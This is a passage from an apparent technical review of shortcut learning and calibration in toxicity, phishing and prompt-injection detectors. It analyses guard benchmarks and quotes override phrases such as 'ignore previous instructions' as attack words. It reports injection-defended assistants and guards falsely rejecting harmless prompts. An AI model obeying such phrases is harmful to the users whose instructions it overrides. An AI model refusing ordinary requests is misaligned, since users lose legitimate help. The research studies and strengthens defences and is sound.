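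*Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness* (Garg, Limtiaco and colleagues, 2019) gives an example of the same fault in toxicity classifiers, which labelled "Some people are gay" toxic and "Some people are straight" nontoxic.

Dialect can have the same effect as an identity term. Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, estimated the dialect of tweets from their words and trained neural classifiers on two widely used Twitter datasets. The classifier trained on the first dataset flagged 46.3% of inoffensive tweets in African American English as offensive, compared with 9.0% of those in English more typical of white users. With the other dataset, the rates for a false "abusive" label were 26.0% and 4.5%.

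The first classifier was nevertheless more accurate on African American English, at 94.3% compared with 87.5%. This can happen if most tweets in that dialect have an offensive label in the dataset, because a classifier that flags nearly all of them is usually right. A developer who compared only accuracy across dialects would have concluded that the classifier favoured African American users.

Part of the fault here lies in the labels. Sap and colleagues asked paid annotators whether tweets could offend anyone. Ratings of tweets in African American English averaged 0.55 on a scale from 0 to 1 under ordinary instructions, and 0.44 when the instructions mentioned the dialect. If the original labels have the same bias, the 46.3% is probably too low, because it leaves out harmless tweets that the original annotators wrongly labelled offensive. Testing on more data with the same kind of labels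 would not reveal this bias.

*Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (2019) found higher rates of predicted abuse for African American English with all five Twitter datasets it examined. These rates are for classifiers from 2017 to 2019, and a current moderation model could do better or worse.

### Harmless prompts that contain attack words

Many builders of AI assistants use a classifier, called a guard, to screen each prompt for injection. Attack collections are full of phrases such as "ignore previous instructions", which typical requests rarely contain. *InjecGuard* (Li and Liu, 2024) introduced a test called NotInject to find out whether guards flag prompts just for containing such words.

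NotInject has 339 harmless prompts, 113 each with one, two and three attack words. A guard that flags any of them is showing over-defence, which means flagging harmless text because it contains words or forms common in attacks. To find the attack words, researchers ranked the words in a set of attacks and in a set of ordinary prompts by frequency and looked for words that ranked much higher among the attacks. A language model and three people with security expertise removed candidates that had no real connection to attacks. GPT-4o-mini then wrote harmless prompts around the remaining words, and the researchers checked them by hand.

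| Guard | Ordinary harmless prompts flagged | NotInject prompts flagged | Attacks detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| PromptGuard | 73.2% | 99.1% | 97.1% |
| Deepset | 65.9% | 94.7% | 91.5% |
| Fmops | 65.4% | 94.4% | 93.5% |
| ProtectAIv2 | 13.8% | 43.4% | 48.6% |
| LakeraGuard | 9.1% | 12.4% | 53.2% |
| LlamaGuard3 | 4.8% | 0.3% | 28.3% |

The first three guards flagged most harmless prompts of any kind, so attack words explain only part of their failure. The effect of attack words is clearer in ProtectAIv2, which flagged harmless prompts three times as often when they contained such words. It flagged those prompts nearly as often as real attacks. One question it flagged was "Can I ignore this warning appeared in my code?" LlamaGuard3 almost never flagged a NotInject prompt, but it also missed most attacks, so a good result on NotInject is weak evidence of a good guard unless the detection rate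 is also known.

Li and Liu also trained their own guard. Its training data had few attacks in certain formats, such as emails and spreadsheet files, so Li and Liu generated 435 extra examples in those formats, less than 1% of the training data. The share of attacks the guard detected then rose from 70.2% to 76.0%, but the share of NotInject prompts it wrongly flagged also rose, from 24.8% to 35.7%.

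They then added 1,000 harmless prompts built around words that the guard wrongly flagged when they appeared alone, and retrained it from scratch. This reduced the false alarms to 12.7%. However, GPT-4o-mini wrote both these prompts and NotInject from the same instructions, so this is close to testing the guard on data from the same source as its training data. The peer-reviewed version, *PIGuard* by Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), renames the guard.

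Newer guards do much better on NotInject. *Safety Reconstructed* (September 2026) tested several, and some still raised more false alarms as the number of attack words increased. Granite flagged 1.8% of the prompts with one attack word and 10.6% of those with three. Qwen3Guard went from none to 3.5%, or four of 113 prompts. LLaDA-Guard and ShieldGemma flagged none of the prompts.

Some of the progress may be specific to NotInject. *CAPTURE* (2025), for example, puts NotInject's attack words into harmless prompts for training guards. A guard trained this way could do well on NotInject and still overreact to attack words outside that test's list.

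A small set of ordinary prompts can also miss over-defence. In *Beyond Pattern Matching*, Munirathinam (2026) added a detector that compares prompts with known attacks. The detector caused no new false alarms on 56 ordinary harmless prompts, but it raised the false-alarm rate on NotInject from 0.9% to 3.8%.

### Position as a sign of attack

A guard leaves the assistant unchanged, whereas other defences fine-tune it to resist injected instructions. StruQ trains the assistant to follow instructions in one field of the prompt and treat another field as data. SecAlign extends this by training on pairs of desirable and undesirable answers. Li and colleagues tried to vary only the position, one token or the topic of harmless text.

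For position, they put two unrelated questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, into one prompt and checked whether the model answered each.

| Model | Defence | First question rejected | Second question rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 | None | 0.5% | 4.0% |
| Llama-3 | StruQ | 6.0% | 90.0% |
| Llama-3 | SecAlign | 3.5% | 34.0% |
| Mistral | None | 2.7% | 2.3% |
| Mistral | StruQ | 2.4% | 62.2% |
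| Mistral | SecAlign | 1.1% | 89.6% |

With StruQ, Llama-3 answered 60% of the first questions correctly and only 5% of the second. Difficulty doesn't explain the gap, because the questions were paired at random and the undefended models answered both about equally well. Li and colleagues attribute the gap to training data in which injected instructions tend to come late in the prompt.

The 90% figure needs some caution because the Llama-3 prompts put the second question in a separate data field. StruQ trains models to give less weight to instructions in that field, so a defended model that ignores a question there may be doing partly what its developers intended. The Mistral results are better evidence, since both questions were in the same field. When the researchers gave Mistral five questions at once, the version with StruQ responded much less often from the second question onwards, while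 the undefended version's response rate stayed steady. "Rejected" also covers any response without a recognisable answer, including an empty or badly formatted one.

Li and colleagues state that inserting one attack-associated token raises false refusals by up to 50%, while matched control words do not, but their evidence is weaker than the claim suggests. The largest increase in their results is LakeraGuard's, from 9.1% to 58.5%. It compares ordinary harmless prompts with a different set, the 113 NotInject prompts that contain three attack words each. They report no figures for the control words.

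A follow-up test comes much closer to a minimal pair. The researchers removed the attack words from those 113 prompts and ran the guards again:

| Guard | Flagged without the attack words | Flagged with them | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deepset | 86.7% | 87.6% | 0.9 |
| Fmops | 78.7% | 86.7% | 8.0 |
| PromptGuard2 | 1.7% | 11.5% | 9.8 |
| LakeraGuard | 47.7% | 58.5% | 10.9 |
| ProtectAIv2 | 23.8% | 53.9% | 30.1 |

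The words account for most of ProtectAIv2's extra false alarms but only about a fifth of LakeraGuard's. The rest must come from something else in the NotInject prompts, perhaps their subject matter or GPT-4o-mini's style. This test may understate the words' effect, because deleting them can leave a broken sentence that looks suspicious for a new reason.

LakeraGuard's result also conflicts with an earlier count. Its 58.5% rate means 66 false alarms on 113 prompts, but Li and Liu had counted only 42 on all 339. Presumably the commercial service had changed in the meantime, or the two teams used different settings.

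When the researchers asked the fine-tuned assistants to judge the same 113 prompts, the effect was smaller and less consistent. The share of prompts they flagged ranged from 3 percentage points below that of the undefended versions to 12 points above it.

The topic experiment doesn't isolate the effect of topic, because it compares the accuracy of defended and undefended models on exam questions, which are unlike the defences' training data, and includes no familiar topic. Three of the four averages for defended models also match those from the two-question prompts to within a tenth of a point, so the reported loss seems to include the effect of position. The defences lowered MMLU accuracy on first questions alone from 68% to between 55% and 60% for Llama-3, and from 46% to about 30% for Mistral. Either unfamiliar topics or a general loss of ability from fine-tuning could explain these drops.

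### The missing harmless examples

In most of these cases, the developers searched for malicious examples by keyword or took them from a few sources, and had too few harmless examples with the same features. One of the two datasets that Sap and colleagues used began with a search for 1,000 terms from a database of hate speech. Only 17% of its 24,783 tweets were labeled neither hateful nor offensive. A classifier trained on it has few chances to learn that people also use such terms among friends. Similarly, a guard trained on thousands of attacks containing "ignore" needs harmless prompts about ignoring a warning or a typo to learn the difference.

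Like the pound sign in text messages, a keyword such as "ignore" is often real evidence that gets too much weight. Deleting it from a guard's training data would also remove a useful sign of prompt injection.

A detector's errors often harm the people it should protect. *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* points out that abuse often targets the same groups whose posts the classifiers wrongly flag. Those groups may also suffer when classifiers miss abuse. The classifiers that Arango and colleagues tested missed nearly all the hate from unfamiliar authors.

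Who is harmed also depends on what a website does with the score. Dixon and colleagues note that deleting every comment above a threshold harms people who want to write about being gay. If moderators instead review all comments before publication, starting with the highest scores, comments with the word "gay" may appear sooner, delaying everyone else's.

False alarms from prompt injection detectors affect people whose ordinary requests resemble attacks, such as a programmer asking about a warning or a student who puts two questions in one message. A blocked user can often rephrase the request. But if an assistant reads documents automatically, a false alarm may remove a harmless document before anyone knows it was there.

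## Do large language models avoid the problem?

A developer can turn a large language model into a detector by fine-tuning it on labelled mail, which exposes it to the same artefacts as any other classifier. The developer can instead prompt the model to classify each message, without training it on labelled mail. A prompted model cannot have learned from the developer's dataset that "EXTERNAL" means phishing, so it should perform better on mail from a new source.

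### Fine-tuning on one collection or on three

Bobe, Vetaw and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Generalization Failures in Fine-Tuned LLMs*, fine-tuned three open models: Llama 3.1 8B from Meta, Gemma 2 9B from Google and a 12-billion-parameter model from Mistral. They used LoRA, a cheap method that freezes the pretrained weights and trains a small addition to them. Where part of a layer used to multiply its input x by a matrix W, it now computes

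h = Wx + BAx

and training changes only the narrow matrices A and B. If W is 4,096 by 4,096, A and B have 131,072 numbers between them at the size used in the study, less than 1% of the 16.8 million in W. The model keeps most of what it knew about language, but LoRA does not determine which features of the mail the addition relies on. A rule as simple as "stamped means phishing" easily fits into it.

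The researchers trained one version of each model on Enron-Spam alone and another on Enron-Spam, SpamAssassin and a newer corpus of about 18,600 emails. The F1 scores are averages over both classes, weighted by class size.

| Model | Trained and tested on | F1 before fine-tuning | F1 after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | Enron | 0.44 | 0.78 |
| Llama | All three | 0.59 | 0.66 |
| Gemma | Enron | 0.47 | 0.60 |
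| Gemma | All three | 0.50 | 0.91 |
| Mistral | Enron | 0.48 | 0.81 |
| Mistral | All three | 0.70 | 0.84 |

In Bobe and colleagues' tests, fine-tuning improved both Llama and Gemma on Enron and on the mixture. Llama gained 0.34 on Enron, reaching 0.78, and 0.08 on the mixture, reaching 0.66. Gemma gained 0.13 on Enron, reaching 0.60, and 0.41 on the mixture, reaching 0.91. Bobe and colleagues compare the final scores across the two datasets and conclude that Gemma benefits greatly from varied data, while Llama cannot combine it. But the test changed along with the training data, so this comparison doesn't measure the effect of variety, and each model's score before fine-tuning is a fairer reference.

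That reference point is also questionable. Before fine-tuning, Mistral classified 71% of the mixture correctly but no more than 66% of any one collection. Accuracy on a pooled test is a weighted average of the accuracies on its parts, so it cannot exceed the highest of them. Either the mixture contained other emails or one of the figures is wrong.

The scores on Enron are also strangely low. Gemma scored only 0.60, but the task can't be too hard, because DistilBERT, a far smaller model, reached 0.99 on it in the tests by Pajola and colleagues. The scoring method may partly explain the low scores, because it counted any answer that did not begin with "SPAM" or "LEGIT" as an error.

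A further experiment supports this suspicion. Training the models to list warning signs before giving a verdict lowered F1 on the mixture to 0.70 for Gemma and 0.76 for Mistral but raised it to 0.73 for Llama. Llama's precision, averaged over both classes, was 99.9%, yet its accuracy was only 57%. A wrong label in either direction would have lowered precision, so almost all of Llama's errors must have been formatting failures, in which it gave no recognisable label, rather than failures to tell spam from ham.

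The scores in the table show that size and pretraining do not guarantee a good detector after fine-tuning. But they all come from same-source tests, so they can't show whether any of the models would work on mail from a fourth collection. Gemma's 0.91 may well depend on training on all three collections.

### Professional style and doubtful labels

Bobe and colleagues then used feature attributions, which estimate how much each word moved the score, to look for the causes of individual errors. Their best model, the Gemma trained on all three collections, let through a SearchSecurity newsletter that counted as spam in their test. Phrases such as "Security" and "Industry News" pushed the score towards "legitimate" and outweighed "FREE" and "SPONSOR". The researchers infer that the model treats a professional, technical style as a sign of legitimate mail, and they trace this to Enron.

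If the researchers are right, the shortcut is dangerous, because a careful attacker writes like a colleague. But their evidence is a few examples they chose by hand. A professional newsletter is also a poor stand-in for phishing, since many people would call it legitimate if they had subscribed. The model was also trained on SpamAssassin mail, so the shortcut may not come from Enron. Rewriting the same phishing email in formal and informal styles would test the idea much more directly.

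The same Gemma model also served as an auditor of the labels. The researchers counted every email where it disagreed with the label with more than 91% confidence:

| Collection | Emails checked | Possible wrong labels |
|---|---|---|
| SpamAssassin | 3,002 | 19 (1%) |
| Newer phishing corpus | 18,634 | 4,038 (22%) |
| Enron | 33,107 | 5,777 (17%) |

Some of these labels are wrong. One email labelled legitimate opens like a classic Nigerian fraud letter, and another promises "SERIOUS MONEY". But the totals are hard to believe. The auditing model's predictions differed from only 8.7% of the labels in its own held-out test, yet they differed with high confidence from 18% of the labels in the audit, which included many emails it had trained on. If 17% of Enron's labels were wrong at random, DistilBERT also could not have matched 99% of them. Bobe and colleagues do warn that people need to check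 the flagged emails. Until somebody does, the audit mostly measures how often one model's predictions differ from the labels in its training data. A developer who changed the labels to match those predictions would add the model's shortcuts to the dataset.

The paper describes the newer corpus as consisting only of phishing from around 2020, but the audit found thousands of emails in it labelled "legitimate". The corpus comes from a Kaggle dataset, *Phishing Email Detection*. Pajola and colleagues mention a Kaggle dataset of that name that had no source listed on its page, and that a user traced to Enron in a comment. If it is the same dataset, the "modern" corpus also contains Enron mail, and the three collections are less varied than they seem.

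### Prompting without any training mail

Prompted models have done much better on mail from many sources. Pajola and colleagues tested Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o-mini on the eight datasets from their cross-dataset tests, without training either model on them. Both models had F1 scores between 0.86 and 0.95 on every dataset except Chataut. These scores are below the 0.98 or more that DistilBERT reached on the source it was trained on, but usually well above its scores on other sources. For example, DistilBERT trained on CEAS scored 0.67 on SpamAssassin, where GPT-4o-mini scored 0.91. On Chataut, whose labels are in doubt, the prompted models scored only 0.53 and 0.56.

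The researchers also prompted 14 models with the synthetic emails in E-PhishLLM, on which no trained detector had scored above 0.75. Twelve scored at least 0.80. Claude 3.5 Haiku did best, at about 0.95, and GPT-3.5 Turbo did worst, at about 0.70, which is only slightly better than flagging every email.

An F1 of 0.80 doesn't show how usable a detector is, because the detector could be flagging anywhere from none to 54% of the harmless mail. An F1 of 0.95 means the model caught at least 90% of the phishing and flagged at most about 11% of the harmless mail.

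GPT-4o-mini wrote both the phishing and the harmless emails, so recognising text written by a language model does not help to predict the label. The best score also went to a model from a different company.

A stronger version of the objection is that GPT-4o-mini may have written stereotypical phishing emails, of a kind described in other language models' training data. Its instructions for each phishing email specified a type of phishing, an identity to impersonate and a social engineering technique, whereas those for harmless emails specified things like content, sender and tone. Real attackers have no reason to stick to stereotypes. The good results on the older datasets count against this explanation, because people wrote those emails, but the models may have had a different advantage there.

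### Were the old emails in the pretraining data?

Enron-Spam, SpamAssassin and the TREC collections have been on the web for about two decades, and anyone can download labeled copies. If a language model was trained on much of the web, its training data could include the test emails, or at least discussions of them. The model may also have learned that researchers use Enron's mail as ham. A high score on these collections is therefore not reliable evidence of how well the model classifies unseen mail, even if the developer never fine-tuned it on them.

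Two comparisons suggest that memorised labels are not the main reason for the good results. First, the three open models in the study by Bobe and colleagues scored only 0.44 to 0.48 on Enron before fine-tuning, so any exposure to it during pretraining did not give them usable labels. Those models are small, however, and larger ones memorise more. Second, most of the prompted models did about as well on E-PhishLLM, which did not exist before 2025, as Gemini and GPT-4o-mini did on the old mail. This would be surprising if the old scores came mainly from memory.

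A developer could check whether a model saw an old email in training by giving it the first half and seeing whether it reproduces the rest. If it doesn't, the model may still have seen the email, since it can retain the gist without the exact words. Testing the model on mail that arrived after its release is safer.

Nearly all these models are also well behind the current ones. *AgentPhishing* (Tan, Li and Zhao, 2026) tested six newer models as assistants that manage an inbox, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. All six had a detection rate of 100% on phishing sampled from the same old public collections, and none followed the instructions in a malicious email. But an email counted as detected if the assistant reported it, archived it, ignored it or unsubscribed. An assistant that ignored an advertisement for pills because the email needed no reply would therefore be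 counted as having detected phishing.

All six models score 100% on the old collections, so those scores no longer distinguish good current models from better ones. Several of the models did much worse on new emails written specifically to deceive them.

### The wording of the prompt

A prompted detector has no training set to overfit, but its results depend heavily on how the developer phrases the question. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B to judge 10,054 prompts, some harmless and some with indirect injections, which are malicious instructions hidden in material such as emails or tool output. Only the instructions to the judge changed between tests. The last column, which is not from the paper, gives the share of flags that would be correct if 1 prompt in 100 were an attack.

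| Instructions to the judge | Attacks caught | Harmless prompts flagged | Correct flags at 1 attack in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic question | 11.0% | 1.4% | 7% |
| Names indirect injection | 23.5% | 0.5% | 32% |
| Includes three examples | 46.0% | 3.5% | 12% |
| Gives it the role of security analyst | 93.0% | 18.9% | 5% |

A developer would conclude that the model misses nearly all indirect injections after trying only the basic question, but would think the problem solved after trying only the analyst role and looking just at the detection rate.

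Part of the variation between prompt wordings works like a change of threshold, since the wording that catches the most attacks also raises the most false alarms. But naming the attack in the prompt more than doubled the detection rate while lowering false alarms, so the model became better at telling attacks from harmless text. A developer can't adjust the model's threshold smoothly, because it answers yes or no instead of giving a score. A fifth wording asked the model to reason first, but its answers on the attacks broke off before they reached a readable verdict.

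In the analyst role, the judge wrongly flagged 41% of the prompts from OpenOrca, a collection of ordinary instructions, and 91% of the harmless emails from BIPIA, an injection dataset. It could barely distinguish those emails from attacks. This resembles the over-defence of trained guards, although nobody had trained this judge on labelled attacks. Something about the form of the text, or about being told to act as a security analyst, was enough to cause the false alarms.

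Llama's internal vectors probably contained the information needed for a better verdict. Fomin also trained a simple linear classifier on these vectors and tested it on datasets left out of its training. It caught 68.2% of the indirect injections and flagged 3.4% of the harmless prompts, compared with 46.0% and 3.5% for the judge with three examples. These results are for one small model from 2024, and a current model may depend less on the wording.

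Adding examples to a prompt also weakens the protection that prompting offers, because the examples are a very small training set. If all the malicious examples come from one campaign and all the harmless ones from one company, the model could rely on an artefact of those sources. Even so, in *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Zero-shot and Few-shot Phishing URL Detection* (2026), six examples substantially improved the detection of phishing web addresses by three prompted models, and the best model classified 94% of addresses correctly.

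### When a language model wrote the mail

Language models have also created a new artefact in training data. Researchers can't easily publish private mail, so they increasingly use language models to generate training emails, and attackers use the same tools. If a language model wrote most of the malicious emails in a dataset and people wrote most of the harmless ones, a detector can learn to identify machine-written text instead of malicious text.

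Suppose a language model wrote 80% of the phishing emails in a training set but only 2% of the legitimate ones, because the legitimate emails come from old archives. A classifier trained on this set learns to add ln(0.80/0.02), or 3.69, to the logit for "malicious" when an email shows signs of machine writing. Now suppose it is used on an inbox where suppliers draft 60% of their ordinary emails with an AI assistant. If attackers use one as often as in the training data, the classifier should add only ln(0.80/0.60), or 0.29. It therefore makes the odds of "malicious" 30 times too high for each AI-drafted email.

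A weak detector can look robust if it is tested on phishing written by language models but not on harmless email written by them. Kulal, Arannonu and colleagues (2025), in *Robust ML-based Detection of Conventional, LLM-Generated, and Adversarial Phishing Emails*, trained their models on phishing from a single archive, Millersmiles, and harmless email (ham) from Enron alone. Their deployment test used newer phishing from Millersmiles and Nazario, but its ham also came from Enron, and accuracy was 94.26%. They then added a test on phishing written by ChatGPT and Llama. A detector that had only learned to recognise Enron's mail would flag all of this phishing because it does not look like Enron's. The test would need to include ham written by the same language models to rule this out.

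When one model writes both classes, authorship is no longer a clue, but the problem remains. *Explainable Large Language Model (LLM)-Based Detection of Advanced Social Engineering Tactics*, Monaghan's thesis at the National College of Ireland, describes about 100,000 emails that GPT-4o wrote from two scripts. One script was for everyday office messages, and the other was for messages that manipulate the reader through fear, urgency, guilt and similar themes. Monaghan trained three variants each of DistilBERT, RoBERTa and GPT-Neo, and all nine scored a perfect F1 of 1.0 on held-out emails from the same set.

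Monaghan suspected that the models relied on shortcuts and removed link placeholders, repeated sentences such as "Your account will be suspended" and recurring names such as "John Smith". The scores on held-out synthetic mail were still perfect. On a public dataset, F1 ranged from 0.20 to 0.69. The thesis's precision, recall and accuracy figures imply that 52% of that dataset is malicious, so flagging every email would give an F1 of 0.68 and an accuracy of 52%. The best model barely beat that F1, though its accuracy of 62% was somewhat better.

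GPT-4o wrote both classes, so the perfect scores can't come from recognising machine writing. The models more likely learned to tell which script had produced an email. Real manipulation was one difference between the scripts, but any phrasing that consistently accompanied it would have separated the classes just as well.

Shortcuts do not explain the whole drop, however. The public dataset seems to be the Kaggle file that pools six old collections, since both have the same share of malicious emails, and most of the malicious emails in that file are ordinary spam. A model that had learned perfectly to recognise a threatening message from a fake boss would still miss an advertisement for pills. Some of the thesis's figures also conflict. The standard DistilBERT has an F1 of 0.64 in one table and 0.085 in another, so the exact scores are less reliable than the general pattern.

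### Giving both classes the same cues

Winokur, Treiman and colleagues (September 2026) designed the dataset in *Nebulon Enterprise Simulated Threats for Phishing Research (NEST-Phish)* to avoid this. They used ChatGPT 5.2 to write pairs of emails to staff at a fictional company. Each pair had one harmless and one phishing email, with the same subject and a similar tone. Harmless emails could contain links, deadlines or generic greetings, and some phishing emails seemed to come from a colleague. Reviewers removed 23 emails whose clues were contradictory or unclear, which left 77 harmless and 69 phishing emails.

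Both classes contain every cue that the researchers tracked, but not equally often. The last column gives the amount that each cue would add to the logit by itself, calculated as in the earlier examples:

| Cue | In harmless emails | In phishing | Term if present |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attachment | 24.7% | 27.5% | +0.11 |
| Link | 51.9% | 66.7% | +0.25 |
| Generic greeting | 45.5% | 60.9% | +0.29 |
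| External sender | 18.2% | 73.9% | +1.40 |
| Request for personal information | 6.5% | 31.9% | +1.59 |
| Urgent language | 10.4% | 62.3% | +1.79 |

Links and attachments are weak predictors of the label here, so a classifier can't do well by flagging every email that has one. An external sender is still substantial evidence of phishing, though far weaker evidence than the "EXTERNAL" stamp in the invented example. If most real mail from outside a company is harmless, a model trained on these emails would again overestimate the risk of emails from suppliers like Tom.

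Thirty people who had just taken a short training course classified 82.1% of the emails correctly. They recognised 88.8% of the harmless emails but only 74.7% of the phishing emails. A random forest that used only word counts from the sender, subject and body correctly classified 95.9% of the emails it had not been trained on.

The forest, a simple model trained on about 130 emails, beat people by 14 percentage points, which is a warning sign. Pairing should have made the task harder, because the training email most similar to a phishing email will often be its harmless twin. The forest must have relied on words that separate the classes across many subjects. Some could be real signs of phishing that people may overlook, such as the domain of a fake sender. Others could be words that ChatGPT tends to use when asked to write phishing emails. Logistic regression on the same text reached only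 75.3%, so the useful clues may lie in combinations of words, or the forest may suit such a small dataset better.

Winokur and colleagues present these scores as a proof of concept and did not test the classifiers on real company mail. An easier first check would be to have another language model write new pairs from the same scenarios and see whether the forest still gets 96% of them right.

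## How sure are the wrong answers, and can the score be repaired?

A detector's mistakes would do less harm if they had scores near 0.5, because operators could have a person review those messages and act automatically only on the rest. This works only if the scores on new mail are roughly right, or if someone can correct them.

### Measuring calibration

The usual measure of how far scores are from the true frequencies is the expected calibration error, or ECE. Researchers sort messages into bins of similar scores, often 10 or 15 bins, and compare the average score in each bin with the share of its messages that are malicious:

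ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |average score in bin b − share malicious in bin b|

Here n_b is the number of messages in bin b, and N is the total. An ECE of 0.05 means the scores are off by 5 percentage points on average.

The invented classifier from earlier has two features, a stamp and a request for login details, so it gives only four different scores, and each can have its own bin. Its ECE is zero on mail from its training sources. The table shows what happens in the inbox where 1 message in 100 is phishing, assuming that half the messages in each class have the stamp.

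| Email has | Score | Share of inbox | Truly phishing | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stamp and request | 0.999 | 2.8% | 10.8% | 0.025 |
| Stamp only | 0.974 | 47.2% | 0.4% | 0.458 |
| Request only | 0.548 | 2.8% | 10.8% | 0.012 |
| Neither | 0.041 | 47.2% | 0.4% | 0.017 |
| **Total** | | | | **0.512** |

The expected calibration error rises from 0 to 0.51, mostly because of harmless email with the stamp. Correcting every logit for the rarity of phishing would lower it to 0.16, and the remaining error comes from the stamp.

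Many papers use a slightly different version, which compares the model's confidence in its predicted label with the share of predictions that are correct. A score of 0.03 then counts as 97% confidence in "harmless".

### How overconfident are text classifiers?

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues found in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) that the networks of the time were typically overconfident, with an ECE between 0.04 and 0.10 on most datasets. The ECE was 0.08 for a network that sorted news articles by topic and 0.07 for one that judged film reviews. Larger networks tended to do worse. The researchers' explanation matches the earlier account of why weights keep growing during training.

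*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves a stronger result for a common type of network. Multiplying all the features of almost any input by a larger and larger number makes the network's confidence in one of the classes approach 1. In a simpler model, pasting the text of Tom's invoice twice has a similar effect. It doubles every word count, which raises the logit from 4.68 to 9.86 and the score from 0.99 to 0.99995, although the second copy adds no evidence. The theorem requires features that can grow without limit, so it doesn't apply directly to a language model that reads word pieces from a fixed vocabulary.

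Recent ECE figures for phishing email vary a lot. In *Trustworthiness Calibration Framework for Phishing Email Detection Using Large Language Models*, Ganiuly and Smaiyl (2025) first corrected the scores using held-out mail from the same collections, then reported an ECE of 0.030 for GPT-4, 0.034 for Llama 3 8B and 0.043 for a fine-tuned DeBERTa, a language model somewhat larger than DistilBERT. *JEV vs. LLMs* (2026) reports much higher ECEs for four newer systems: 0.16 for Jev and Nemotron 3 Ultra, 0.18 for Gemini and 0.22 for Llama 4 Maverick. The two studies used different emails and methods, so the gap doesn't show that newer models are worse calibrated.

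*On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024) found that guard models for AI assistants tended to be overconfident and were significantly miscalibrated under attack.

A low ECE can also hide the most important errors, which are missed attacks. Suppose 1 prompt in 1,000 is an attack and a detector gives every prompt a score of 0.001. Its ECE is zero, but it misses every attack and is nearly certain each one is harmless. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) makes this argument formally and describes a released prompt-injection detector that looked well calibrated overall but was severely miscalibrated on attacks alone.

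Bihani and Rayz (2024) argue in *The Reliability Paradox* that well-calibrated models tend to rely more on shortcuts. They fine-tuned five language models on eight text datasets. On news topics, the models had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.01, but 92% to 97% of their predictions relied on words strongly associated with a label. However, this measure counts "awesome" in a positive review as a shortcut, so it can't separate artefacts from real evidence.

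Some of the study's calibration figures are also doubtful. On film reviews, the models had F1 scores of 0.90 to 0.95 but an ECE of 0.44 to 0.47, which is very high for such accurate models. Comparing accuracy with the probability of "positive", even when the model chose "negative", would produce errors of about this size. The study is therefore weak evidence that good calibration goes with reliance on shortcuts.

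### A detector with an F1 of 0.988

Research on prompt-injection detectors gives the clearest evidence of how confident a detector's mistakes can be. In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) trained three detectors on 27,093 prompts and tested them on 3,918 held-out prompts from the same sources. They also built a stress set of 1,472 harmless prompts that discuss security, system prompts or the behaviour of AI models. They took 872 of these from three public collections of instructions and conversations, and wrote the other 600 to resemble attacks.

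The public prompts were chosen by topic, not because a detector had flagged them. Two people checked whether 200 prompts from the stress set were harmless and agreed on 199, so mislabelled attacks can't explain much of the result.

The figures below are averages over five training runs. The threshold is 0.5 in every column except the last, which shows the lowest share of public prompts each detector could flag at any threshold that kept its same-source F1 at 0.95 or more.

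| Detector | Same-source F1 | Same-source harmless prompts flagged | Public stress prompts flagged | Written stress prompts flagged | Lowest possible for public prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.988 | 1.2% | 31.4% | 48.1% | 22.6% |
| DistilBERT | 0.983 | 2.5% | 46.1% | 48.4% | 27.7% |
| TF-IDF with logistic regression | 0.966 | 5.1% | 46.2% | 33.2% | 24.1% |

DeBERTa made few mistakes on familiar prompts but flagged nearly a third of the harmless public ones. Most of these mistakes had extreme scores. In one training run, 62.8% of the whole stress set scored 0.1 or less, 32.1% scored 0.9 or more, and only about 5% scored in between.

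Shire and Kim looked for a threshold that would keep F1 at 0.95 or more while flagging at most 10% of the public prompts. None of the three detectors had one in any run. DeBERTa's best run still flagged 15.0%, and DistilBERT's best flagged 12.3%. Even 10% is generous, since few companies would accept an assistant that blocked one in ten legitimate security questions.

Across the five runs, which differed only in random seed, the threshold that gave DeBERTa the best F1 on validation data ranged from 0.01 to 0.904. The variation made little difference to performance because so few prompts had scores between those extremes. A published threshold of 0.904 doesn't necessarily mean the developer was cautious, since another run could have given 0.01.

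Shire and Kim deliberately chose hard prompts, so the 31.4% does not estimate the false-positive rate in ordinary use. If 1 harmless prompt in 50 resembled the public ones and the rest resembled those in the same-source test, DeBERTa's overall false-positive rate would rise from 1.2% to 1.8%. In a tool for security staff, the rate could be far higher.

The public prompts can be classified. A detector released by ProtectAI flagged only 8.3% of them, although its F1 on the main test was 0.904 and it flagged 41% of the written prompts.

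Shire and Kim suspect that their detectors rely on words and forms that often accompany attacks. In the logistic regression, "disregard", "system" and "instructions" have large weights towards "attack", and such words are common in the harmless public prompts. DeBERTa flagged 59% of public prompts with instruction-like phrases such as "act as a", compared with 25% of the others. But the researchers did not examine which features DeBERTa uses, and they call the shortcut explanation a hypothesis.

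Classifiers may also have learned to treat text that GPT-4o-mini had not rewritten as a sign of an attack. GPT-4o-mini had rewritten the harmless training prompts taken from public collections, while about half the attacks came from existing attack datasets, apparently without rewriting. This can't explain everything, though, because DistilBERT flagged only 0.2% of harmless medical texts and 1% of financial ones from outside collections. Retraining with extra harmless examples helped mainly on the written prompts, so it doesn't show which explanation is right.

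### What temperature scaling can and cannot change

The standard repair for overconfident scores is temperature scaling, which divides every logit z by one constant T:

corrected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−z/T))

Developers choose the T that gives the lowest cross-entropy loss on held-out messages. A value above 1 moves all scores towards 0.5. In tests by Guo and colleagues, choosing T this way lowered the ECE from 0.08 to 0.04 for news topics and from 0.07 to 0.02 for film reviews. They assumed that the held-out and later test examples came from the same distribution.

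For DeBERTa, Shire and Kim found an average temperature (T) of 2.02. Dividing by this value lowers the logit of a prompt scored 0.999 from 6.91 to 3.42, which gives a new score of 0.97. The correction reduced the expected calibration error (ECE) on familiar prompts from 0.011 to 0.005, but DeBERTa flagged 38.25% of the full stress set both before and after.

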